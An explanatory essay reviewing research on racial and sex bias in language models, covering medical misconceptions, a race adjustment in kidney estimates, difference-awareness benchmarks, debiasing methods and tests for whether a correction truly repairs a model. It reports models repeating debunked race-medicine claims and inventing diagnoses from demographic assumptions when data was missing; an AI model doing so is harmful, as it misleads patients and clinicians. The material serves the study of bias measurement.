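Some stereotypes are factually false, so correcting them involves no dispute about norms. One example is the belief that Black people have thicker skin than white people. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that half of the white medical students and junior doctors in one sample held false beliefs about biological differences between the races, and that those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

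Language models have learned debunked medical claims about race. In 2023, doctors asked four commercial models nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. Every model repeated at least one such claim, though often not in all five attempts. All four gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness, but all correctly denied that white people have larger brains.

A false belief can also affect a model's answers without appearing in them. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation from 2009 also raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. This adjustment can make damaged kidneys look healthier and delay treatment, and medical societies have since abandoned it. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026)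 asked three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented patients. They then fitted an equation of the same form to each model's answers to measure how much the model added for Black patients.

| | Added for Black patients | Estimate when a white patient's is 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Equation from 2009 | 15.9% | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 15.3% | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.8% | 55 |

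Doctors usually treat a value that stays below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease. GPT-4 and Claude would therefore have put the white patient in the example below 60 and the Black patient above it, even though both had the same blood test result. Claude's adjustment was larger than the discredited one. Gemini's result shows that a language model need not make this error. All three models date from 2023 or 2024.

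The newest evidence on decisions is more reassuring. In November 2026, Young and Matthews published a test of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give them opioids. The researchers changed only the patient's race and sex, either stating them or signalling them with a name. On 50 cases written by clinicians, no group's average pain rating differed from that of white men by more than 0.17 points. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The few differences that stood out within one model favoured Black patients.

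The results for opioids were less certain. In a first experiment with four open models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. The share of answers recommending the high dose for the same white male patients ranged from 6% to 93% across models, so a hospital's choice of model could matter much more than a patient's race.

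This study did not ask the models whether any of the old claims were true, so a model could pass it and still give a student false information about skin. The cases also contained all the information the models needed, and group statistics may have more influence when some is missing. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases when researchers left out the medical images, and that the models used assumptions about the patient's demographic group to do so.

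### Do models exaggerate real differences?

A model can also learn a true statistic but exaggerate the difference between groups. Image classifiers have exaggerated the link between gender and activities such as cooking. To show that a language model exaggerates, a researcher has to compare its estimate with the real figure, because an estimate can sound like a stereotype and still be too low.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a US hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked how likely it was that the man was the doctor. GPT-4o's median answer was about 73% and Claude's about 67%. In the US, roughly 60% of doctors are men and nearly 90% of nurses are women. If a doctor and a nurse chosen at random are a man and a woman, the odds that the man is the doctor are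 therefore about 0.6 × 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.1, or 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. Both models understated the difference between men and women rather than exaggerating it.

The models did exaggerate in another way, by turning a strong tendency into a rule without exceptions. When asked what share of nurses perform surgery, they answered exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials, whereas people tended to allow for a few.

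Vitali and Banaji mainly wanted to know whether models would condemn someone else for using such statistics. The models first estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot of a plane, and relied on sex to decide. They then read about Person X, who learns that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. People gave X median ratings of 3 to 4 on scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale, and Claude's was 1.

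The researchers call this hypocrisy, which is only partly fair. If no nurse performs surgery, as the models estimated, then anyone who has performed it must be a doctor, and X is wrong to think the man more likely to be one. By the models' own figures, X deserved a low rating for accuracy. But the models also rated X harshly for thinking that, of a man and a woman who had each carved a pig, the man was more likely to be a butcher. Many people who carve a pig are not butchers, so the share of butchers who are men is relevant there. Unlike people, the models were no more lenient about butchers than about doctors. They seem to have learned a norm against drawing conclusions from sex without learning when it applies.

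### When equal treatment gives a false answer

A rule against distinguishing between groups can produce falsehoods. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of America's Founding Fathers or of Nazi-era German soldiers got pictures of racially diverse groups. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. A range makes sense for pictures of doctors, since doctors vary, but the race of the Founding Fathers is a historical fact. In the University of Maryland's *To make better AI, stop tackling problems whack-a-mole style*, Resnik says that when a problem is fixed this way in one place, it appears in another.

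Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found similar mistakes in text. Claude said that the US military has the same fitness requirements for men and women, and Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. The researchers blame the way their field measures fairness. Of the 37 tests of bias in language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

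They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it does not. Four sets concern facts, including US law. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews (it may). The other four sets concern value judgments, such as whether anyone should make a special effort to recruit Black Americans into a particular occupation.

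| Number of answers | Picks the first group | Picks the second group | Says there is no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group is the right answer | A | B | C |
| "No difference" is the right answer | D | E | F |

The researchers calculate two scores:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

The first measure is the share of real differences that the model identifies correctly. The second falls when the model picks a group in questions where the groups do not differ. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they do not. A model that picks the right group in 600 of the questions with a difference, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of those without one, scores 60% on the first measure and 75% (600 of 800) on the second. A model that always says there is no difference scores zero on the first measure and has no score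 on the second, because it never picks a group. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever the groups differ, scores 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 95% on two popular fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues also tried four prompts that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, and in nearly every case difference awareness got worse. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness but also made them report more differences that did not exist.

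Changes inside a network can destroy true information in the same way. One of Shan and Mueller's edits led a model to associate almost every occupation with a bachelor's degree.

Questions about facts and values should be treated separately. A model that gets US law wrong has made a mistake, but the test also marks a model wrong for opposing a special effort to recruit Black Americans, which is a position in a political dispute. Wang and colleagues accept that people will disagree with some of their values, and advise users to choose the question sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. The questions are also multiple-choice, and many apply only to the US.

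Models can also treat groups differently in ways that older stereotypes would not predict. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave ChatGPT 20 sentences with masculine stereotypes and 20 with feminine ones, and asked it to describe a likely writer of each. ChatGPT attributed masculine sentences to women more often than it attributed feminine sentences to men. It consistently attributed a misspelled sentence about loving football to a female writer. The researchers think this reflects a society that has encouraged women to take on traditionally male roles more than it has encouraged men to take on traditionally female ones.

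GPT-4 also rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as more acceptable than abusing a woman. It rated a woman's violence against a man for this purpose as acceptable, but not a man's violence against a woman. The difference did not appear for torture, and it disappeared when Fulgu and Capraro asked the model directly to rank moral violations. They suggest that the difference appears for the kinds of violence central to debates about gender equality. If so, the model has again learned which topics are sensitive without learning a consistent principle.

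### Teaching a model when groups differ

Wang and colleagues' questions can be used to test both replies to Resnik. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training could supply the missing norms. They trained Llama-3-8B on 4,800 examples written by a teacher model. Accuracy improved, but the model's explanations became more harmful, a problem they call harm drift. They therefore compared its answers with those of the original model, used the teacher model to write better versions of the harmful ones, and trained the model again. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8% (guessing among the three options would give about 33%), and the explanations became less harmful.

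This is good evidence that training after pretraining can teach a model more about when groups differ. But nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, and the software that judged harm was not designed for answers that have to mention groups. The norms came from the teacher and the people who wrote the questions, so Resnik could fairly object that one set of human judgments had replaced another. That objection does not apply to questions about US law, because lawyers can check the answers.

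Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, address the other premise, that models cannot make the distinction. They suspect that models often can, but default to treating everyone the same because that rule is easier. To test this, they split each question about values into two steps. The model first says whether the situation calls for equal treatment or for recognising a difference, then uses that label to answer the question. They tested ten models on four sets of questions, and models showed the highest difference awareness with the two-step method in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. The method usually did better than asking the model to remove bias from its answer.

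The researchers also gave seven open models the same questions with one label and then the other, and recorded which units in each network changed most. Switching off the units linked to recognising differences reduced difference awareness by about 17% on average. Switching off those linked to equal treatment reduced correct equal-treatment answers by about 35%. Switching off random units had a much smaller effect. When the questions had no label, the equal-treatment units were more active on over 70% of questions in six of the seven models.

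This is closer to the evidence Resnik asks for, because it does not depend only on a model's statements about itself. But Zhang and colleagues supplied the labels in this experiment, so it shows that the models can follow either rule when told which one applies. It does not show that they can identify the right rule without the labels.

Most models did badly when they had to choose the label themselves. Half of the questions in each set call for equal treatment, but Llama-3-8B labelled at least 98.9% of each set as calling for recognising a difference. GPT-5.6 Luna gave that label to 96.7% of the questions about recruitment and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. The two-step method's success is therefore less impressive, because a model that gives this label to nearly every question will tend to score well on difference awareness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut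 has moved from the second step to the first. On two of the four sets, giving the models the correct label barely improved their answers.

So far, the evidence supports the reply about later training better than the one about what models have already learned. Developers can teach a model particular distinctions, especially where someone can check the facts. Nobody has shown that a model can reliably identify on its own which true generalisations it should ignore.

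### Who decides what the correct answer is?

Researchers can accept that groups differ and still want models to treat them identically. Their best argument is that a group's average is a poor guide to a particular applicant. The average may also reflect past discrimination or come from records too distorted to show the true rate. A widely used model that relies on it will make the same mistake about many people. Equal treatment is also easy to check by swapping names. Wang and colleagues think the field relies on this standard too much, but they acknowledge that it is convenient and note that recent US law has moved towards it.

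Researchers who put accuracy first can reply that a model has to know about group differences to help anyone reduce them. A model that denies that an occupation employs few Black people cannot help an employer find out why. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that medical models that ignore race can be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that consider it. A man who asks whether he has to register for the military draft also needs an answer that depends on his sex.

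The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since one mostly concerns decisions about individuals and the other questions about groups. The hard cases are policies that treat groups differently on purpose, such as affirmative action, and decisions about individuals where the group statistic is accurate and ignoring it does harm, as in some medical diagnoses.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies only to the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully, respecting historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write both requirements into their contracts.

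The best case for the order is that a government needs accurate answers from the software it buys, and citizens should not have to guess what values a company has built into it. Gemini's pictures, which the order cites, show that the problem was real. The order also lets companies meet part of the neutrality condition by disclosing the instructions they give their models, which is sensible because it reveals choices that would otherwise stay hidden.

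But the order's idea of neutrality is not itself neutral, because it calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading. Whether either of these explains a particular gap, such as the one in pain treatment, is partly a question of fact. A model that followed the evidence might have to mention them, so the order's two conditions could conflict.

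In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) prefers that models form beliefs by explicit rules that people can challenge and revise, rather than by rules fixed by an authority with a privileged view of the truth. The argument is mainly about how models should weigh the source of a claim, but it also applies to claims about groups. A developer could publish which group statistics its model may use, for which decisions and why. Doctors could then object to an adjustment for race in kidney tests, and opponents of affirmative action could see where the model had taken a side.

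## How can researchers tell a repaired model from one that hides its bias?

After deciding which uses of group information are wrong, a developer has to check whether a correction has ended those uses. The usual evidence is a better benchmark score, but a score can improve because the model judges people more fairly, because it has become worse at language, or because it has learned to handle one kind of question.

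### A perfect score for guessing

On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a model that picks at random between the stereotyped sentence and its alternative gets the ideal score of 50%. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) uses this example to warn that such benchmarks can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased.

They compared five techniques on BERT, GPT-2 and two related models. They measured bias with StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT, which measures whether a model's representations of short sentences place one group's words closer to certain concepts than another's. The table shows religious bias in GPT-2. In the table, augmentation means further training on text with religious words such as "church" and "mosque" swapped.

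| Religious bias in GPT-2 | SEAT (ideally 0) | StereoSet (ideally 50%) | CrowS-Pairs (ideally 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.38 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.14 | 63.6% | 51.4% |
| Deleting a religion direction | 0.55 | 59.6% | 35.2% |

On CrowS-Pairs, augmentation almost eliminated the bias, but on StereoSet it made no improvement. Deleting a direction improved the result on StereoSet, worsened it on SEAT, and overcorrected on CrowS-Pairs, where the model came to prefer the anti-stereotyped sentences. Chance explains some of this disagreement, because CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, and a model with no preference could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%.

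Deleting a gender direction gave GPT-2 its largest improvement on StereoSet's gender questions, from 62.7% to 56.1%, where 50% means no overall preference for stereotypes. It also raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, from 30 to 65. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting worse at predicting text in general.

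The most consistent technique in the comparison was one that Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021. It prompts a model to write discriminatory text, identifies which words become more probable, and makes those words less probable in the real answer. It doesn't change the weights or the representations, so everything the model has learned stays in place.

### Do word associations predict biased decisions?

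These benchmarks examine a model's representations or its probabilities for sentences. Developers care about them mainly because they expect a lower score to mean fairer behaviour in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this expectation on word embeddings. They used WEAT, the word-association test that Caliskan's team had introduced and on which SEAT builds. It compares two sets of group words, A and B, with two sets of concept words, X and Y:

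association of w = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

effect size = (average association in X − average association in Y) / standard deviation

Suppose A contains male words, B female words, X career words and Y family words. If, on average, career words are 0.10 closer to the male words and family words are 0.10 closer to the female words, and the standard deviation of all these associations is 0.125, the effect size is 0.20 / 0.125 = 1.6.

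Goldfarb-Tarrant's team built systems for coreference resolution in English and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They then made the underlying embeddings less or more biased, either by removing training sentences that fitted or contradicted a stereotype, or by moving the vectors of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together. If WEAT predicted bias in use, the systems' error gaps between groups would have risen and fallen with the WEAT score.

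Across hundreds of trained models, no such pattern held reliably. The clearest link was in coreference, where the test and the task both involve careers, but it appeared with word2vec embeddings and not with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with one kind of error was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the training sentences. The choice of embedding could also reverse the bias. Before any correction, systems using fastText were 10 percentage points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while systems using word2vec were 4 points less precise.

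Later work has narrowed this result without overturning it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the applications' own tests, so both measures covered the same bias. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference but little or none for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a coreference system whose accuracy scores on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences differed by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

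*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in use when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When the internal measure was computed on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in bias in use. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports a similar gap between a model's associations and its decisions. A word-association score is therefore a reason to test a model's decisions for bias, but it can't replace those tests.

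### Corrections that fine-tuning overrides

Companies often fine-tune a pretrained model for a particular task, and a correction made beforehand may not survive. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from their biographies. In some runs they first deleted a gender direction from its embeddings, at strengths up to 50 times the standard one. The deletion reduced the model's tendency to associate pronouns with occupations. But after fine-tuning, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon was male rather than female, regardless of the strength of the deletion.

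A version of RoBERTa fine-tuned from random weights, without pretraining, ended up with nearly the same gaps across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). The gaps followed the fine-tuning data much more closely than they followed the pretrained model's associations. Even so, they hardly changed when Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation in the fine-tuning data. As with the cooking photographs, balancing the numbers of men and women does not remove the other differences between them in the data.

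Pretraining mattered more in a second task, flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers deleted every comment containing certain identity terms from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, probably because its pretraining data included the word as an insult. The model without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias. So pretraining can pass on a bias, even though editing the embeddings beforehand did little to stop it.

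Other corrections may last longer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained models to reduce bias on one or more tasks, replaced the final layer, and fine-tuned them on a new task without further correction. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the new task. Steed's team considers this compatible with its own results, because in both cases fine-tuning overwrote what the model had learned before.

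Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, offer a possible explanation. They measured how easily a probe learns to predict gender from each layer by calculating how many times shorter a list of people's genders becomes when it is encoded using the probe's predictions. Fine-tuning on occupations sharply reduced this figure, especially in the last layers. If fine-tuning rewrites the representations, cleaning them first will achieve little, and much of the remaining bias may lie in the new classification layer.

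Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that a model's benchmark score can improve while its representations encode more gender information. Extra training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, improved BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 58.0% to 57.3% but raised the figure for encoded gender in the last layer from 23.5 to 24.6. Both changes are small. In a larger version of BERT, applying counterfactual augmentation after pretraining lowered the figure only from 23.1 to 20.3, while using it from the start of training lowered the figure to 12.0.

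Most of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned as classifiers. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) points out that the evidence may not apply to today's chatbots, which people mostly use through prompts. Prompting does not retrain the model, so no new data overwrites the associations it learned in pretraining.

### Scoring answers instead of probabilities

Users read a chatbot's answers and never see its probabilities. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, a benchmark that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore score complete responses. They compare eight methods on up to seven models. Four of the methods change only the prompting:

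- warning the model about a type of bias;
- asking it to revise its first answer;
- having it rewrite the question to remove bias;
- telling it to reason step by step while avoiding bias.

The other four methods change the model's weights. Two train the model on anti-stereotyped answers. One uses these answers as demonstrations, and the other uses direct preference optimisation, which also penalises the stereotyped alternative. Safe RLHF rewards helpful answers and penalises harmful ones. The task vector method trains a deliberately biased copy of the model, calculates how its weights differ from the original's, and subtracts that difference from the original weights.

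The first set of questions comes from BBQ and lacks the information needed for an answer. One describes an office shared by a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair, and asks who is productive. The score is:

bias-free score = (anti-stereotyped answers + undetermined answers) / all answers

The second set, FairMT-Bench, consists of five-turn conversations. Three automatic judges vote on whether the last reply is biased. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

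| Bias-free score | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Warning | 52.6% | 89.2% |
| Revising the answer | 82.7% | 83.0% |
| Rewriting the question | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.8% | 94.4% |
| Demonstrations | 52.1% | 82.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Task vector | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | 88.7% |

Rewriting the question ranked first of the eight methods on BBQ and last on FairMT-Bench, while Safe RLHF ranked last on BBQ and third on FairMT-Bench. The researchers think rewriting fails in long conversations because the model has trouble rephrasing so much text coherently. Step-by-step reasoning did well on both tests for most models, and prompting generally beat training. The task vector did well on BBQ, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on a test of cause and effect from 94% to 60%, where guessing would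 give 50%.

The scoring rule has a serious weakness because it counts choosing the wheelchair user as the productive one as free of bias, even though nothing in the question supports that answer. A model that always gave the anti-stereotyped answer would score 100%, and one that chose at random would score about 50%. Six of the seven uncorrected models scored between 44% and 54%, so the score alone can't show whether they were applying stereotypes in about half of the cases or guessing. The questions also required the models to choose one of two people, which may explain why GPT-4o mini scored only 46.9%, when the older GPT-4 had almost always said that it lacked the information.

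Successful prompting helps someone who writes the prompts for a hiring tool, but it is not evidence that the model has been repaired. Xu's team itself suggests that the prompts only override the stereotypes stored in the weights.

### What makes a measure of bias trustworthy?

A doctoral dissertation by van der Wal (2026), *Taking a Step Back*, borrows a framework for such problems from psychology. Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, so they use IQ tests as an imperfect substitute and have developed standards for judging how well a test does this. Van der Wal applies the same standards to bias in language models.

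Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results. Researchers can check whether a score stays the same when they reword the instructions, use different test items or sample the answers again. Small Pythia language models received inconsistent scores on the CrowS-Pairs bias test when developers retrained them from different random starting points. Either the test is unreliable or the starting point affects which biases a model learns, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone.

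Hiring audits have a similar problem. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that researchers have reported discrimination both for and against women and ethnic minorities, even in the same model, GPT-3.5. It attributes these contradictions to small differences in audit design. *BiAxisBias* (2026) therefore keeps the stereotypes in a test fixed and varies how it asks about them.

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the bias it is meant to measure. A valid score should be related to harmful decisions and unrelated to other traits, such as general ability. For example, a small model that doesn't understand the questions will answer at random and may look fairer than a larger one. The test also has to cover the relevant kinds of bias. A test of gender stereotypes can miss a tendency to treat men as the default.

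Van der Wal's example of an unclear score comes from the document that Google published with its Gemma 1.0 models. The document listed BBQ scores of 62.58 for the smaller model and 92.54 for the larger one, and described the safety results as within acceptable thresholds. It didn't explain what the scores represented or how Google had set the thresholds.

The strongest evidence in this framework is what van der Wal calls intervention validity. If a treatment for anxiety also lowers scores on an anxiety questionnaire, this supports the questionnaire. Similarly, if removing what a measure identifies as bias makes a model's decisions fairer, the measure has probably found a real cause. The pronoun measure in Steed's experiment did badly by this standard, although fine-tuning after the correction may have hidden an effect on the model's decisions.

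### Six tests of repair

No single measure meets all of these standards, so researchers need several kinds of evidence to support a claim that a model is repaired. The experiments on hiring, erasure and alignment suggest six tests.

A repaired model should not show the bias on either direct questions or indirect tasks. GPT-4 would have failed this test, because it rejected stereotypes when asked about them but reproduced them when pairing words. Passing shows that the correction extends beyond direct questions, but the model may still make unfair decisions, because word associations predict decisions poorly. A failure is also ambiguous if the task forces a choice or uses words with other meanings, such as "black".

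A repaired model's bias should also stay absent in realistic contexts. In Karvonen and Marks's study, racial gaps reappeared once the prompt described the employer. Passing a test is stronger evidence when the test is larger and more varied. If changing the name on 300 résumés changes none of the decisions, the true rate of name-dependent decisions could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass such a test 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate also assumes that the résumés and prompts resemble the ones the employer will use.

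The correction must also not harm groups it wasn't aimed at. Chand and colleagues found that scores for other categories got significantly worse in nearly a third of their evaluations. Testers should check each group's acceptance rate as well as the gaps between groups, because a model that rejects everyone has no gaps. A passing result applies only to the groups tested, so a model can treat women and Black applicants well on average but still treat Black women badly.

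Further training should not bring the bias back in a repaired model. When Belrose and colleagues retrained a classifier after erasing gender, about two thirds of the improvement disappeared. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models. Liu and colleagues added their unlearning changes to models that had already learned to follow instructions. This shows that a correction can transfer to another version of a model, but not that it would survive later training.

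The retraining test needs a comparison because new data can itself create a bias. A tester could give the same extra training to the corrected model and to a similar model that never learned the stereotype, as Tian and Rizoiu did in their experiment on false capitals. If the bias appears only in the corrected model, some of the old bias probably remains. If it appears in neither, the correction held up under this training, though other data might still undo it.

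A repair should preserve accurate information about groups. One of Shan and Mueller's edits fails this test because it made the model assign a bachelor's degree to almost every occupation. Passing shows that the model didn't become fairer by losing the facts tested. It doesn't show that the model applies those facts when it should, which many models failed to do on questions about legitimate differences between groups.

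Finally, researchers can change the suspected internal cause of the bias and check whether decisions change as predicted. Nguyen and Tan swapped the race component of two applicants' activations and got the expected decision in up to 85% of test cases. After a successful correction, the same swap should have little effect. Swapping a random component of the same size should have little effect both before and after the correction. Passing this test is good evidence that the correction reached a real cause of the bias, but the model may have other routes to the same decision, which a tester who checks only the known one will miss.

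### A loan model that passes three tests

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess small-business loan applications. The model approves 62% of 1,000 applications when they carry men's names and 50% of the same applications when they carry women's names. A developer edits the weights to remove the influence of gender and then runs all six tests. For comparison, the developer has a similar model that was trained on text without the stereotype.

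| Test | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect task | Score for pairing men's names with business words falls only from 0.60 to 0.55 | No |
| Realistic contexts | With full application files and the bank's own instructions, the name changes 14 of 1,000 decisions, down from 150 | Yes |
| Other groups | Approvals for disabled applicants fall from 55% to 47%, while approvals for other applicants stay the same | No |
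| Further training | After an update on recent loan decisions, the gender gap is 7 points, compared with 1 point in the comparison model | No |
| True knowledge | Correct answers about women's and men's businesses go from 91% to 90% | Yes |
| Internal cause | Swapping the gender component changes 140 of 1,000 decisions before the edit and 10 after it, and a random swap changes about 10 each time | Yes |

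The bank can conclude that an applicant's name now has little effect on decisions about files like these. The internal test suggests that the edit worked by cutting off a real cause of that effect, and the knowledge test makes it unlikely that the edit simply erased the model's knowledge about businesses. The bank could rely on these results for this one purpose if it never updated the model and its applications did not change much.

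The bank cannot conclude that the model is fair, because the edit made the model less likely to approve disabled applicants. The bank should not use the model until this problem is fixed. The developer would then have to run all six tests again, since a second correction could undo the first.

The developer also cannot call the edit a repair. The word-pairing result alone would be weak evidence against a repair, because a model can associate men with business and still assess loans fairly. The return of the gender gap is much stronger evidence. The comparison model received the same update and developed almost no gap, so the new data alone are unlikely to be responsible. The developer could swap the gender component again in the updated model. If decisions again follow the swap, the update has reconnected the old cause. If they do not, the same bias is arising through another route, which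 the developer still has to find.
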